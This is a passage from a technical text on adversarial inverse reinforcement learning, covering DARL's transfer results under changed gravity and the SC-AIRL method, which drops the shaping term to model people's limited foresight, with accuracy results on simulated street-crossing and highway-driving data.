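Policies trained on DARL's reward also earned nearly as much as policies trained on the true reward, while the other adversarial methods failed to learn. Each reward is judged on the policies it produced, so its agreement rate depends on the path that training took. A reward that quickly leads to steady improvement will look more consistent than one that doesn't. Still, state-only AIRL's rate of 0.29 means that most updates that seemed to improve the policy made it worse.

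On the half-cheetah, removing the penalty left a reward that could train a policy under normal gravity, but the policy learned nothing from it when gravity changed. Averaging old discriminators was therefore not enough for transfer, though saving more of them generally gave better results. DARL has the strongest transfer results of the methods in this section, but changing gravity is a limited test because it alters how far each action moves the robot, whereas the failures in the three-state example came from actions that led to a different state entirely. There is also no direct way to choose η without access to the true reward.

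### No shaping term at all

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, removed the shaping term for a different reason. They wanted to model people, who plan only a limited number of steps ahead and look further in some situations than in others. Their method, state-conditional AIRL (SC-AIRL), trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy sums that reward over a different number of steps, n, and uses its own learned value function to estimate the reward after that. After training, another network, the router, learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

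Over n steps, the shaping terms add up to

γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t).

Over an infinite horizon, the final state's contribution to the shaping sum vanishes, but over a short horizon it remains as a bonus for ending in a state with high potential. If Φ were V*, this bonus would equal everything the planner could expect to earn afterwards. A planner looking one step ahead would then make the same choices as one with an infinite horizon, and the differences between horizons would disappear. SC-AIRL therefore sets Φ to zero, which makes the score f = r(s,a).

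Removing the shaping term from the formula does not necessarily remove shaping from the reward. At the matched optimum, r(s,a) would have to equal the log-probability of the person's action, which includes the value of future states. Kim and colleagues therefore do not treat r as the person's true reward or transfer it to new dynamics. They also show that if each value function were exact, the expected training signal would be the same for every horizon n, so the policies differ in foresight only because their value functions contain errors.

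They tested SC-AIRL on 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The table gives the proportion of actions in unseen episodes that each model's most probable choice predicted correctly:

| Model | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One policy with a fixed horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Supervised imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

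Supervised imitation predicts actions best but learns no reward. Among the methods that learn one, SC-AIRL predicts best on both tasks. Dropping the shaping term contributed little to this lead. When the researchers removed only that term from standard AIRL, the probability the model gave to people's actions did not change significantly on either task. Combining policies mattered more. In one highway run, standard AIRL predicted 62.4% of actions, an equal-weight mixture of the SC-AIRL policies predicted 68.8%, and the routed mixture predicted 72.0%. The router also learned directly from the recorded actions, a form of supervised fitting that standard AIRL lacks.

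In the street-crossing task, standard AIRL's shaping term accounted for a median of 41% of the variation in its score, so training did use it. In theory, the division between reward and shaping is arbitrary when the reward depends on the action, but rewards from different training runs of standard AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.85, and SC-AIRL's rewards correlated with them at about 0.75. The networks and the training procedure evidently lead to similar solutions. The learned reward is therefore fairly reproducible, though it can still be wrong. Training also departed from AIRL's derivation by adding rewards from the task itself, such as a penalty for collisions, so the policies were not learning from the demonstrations alone.
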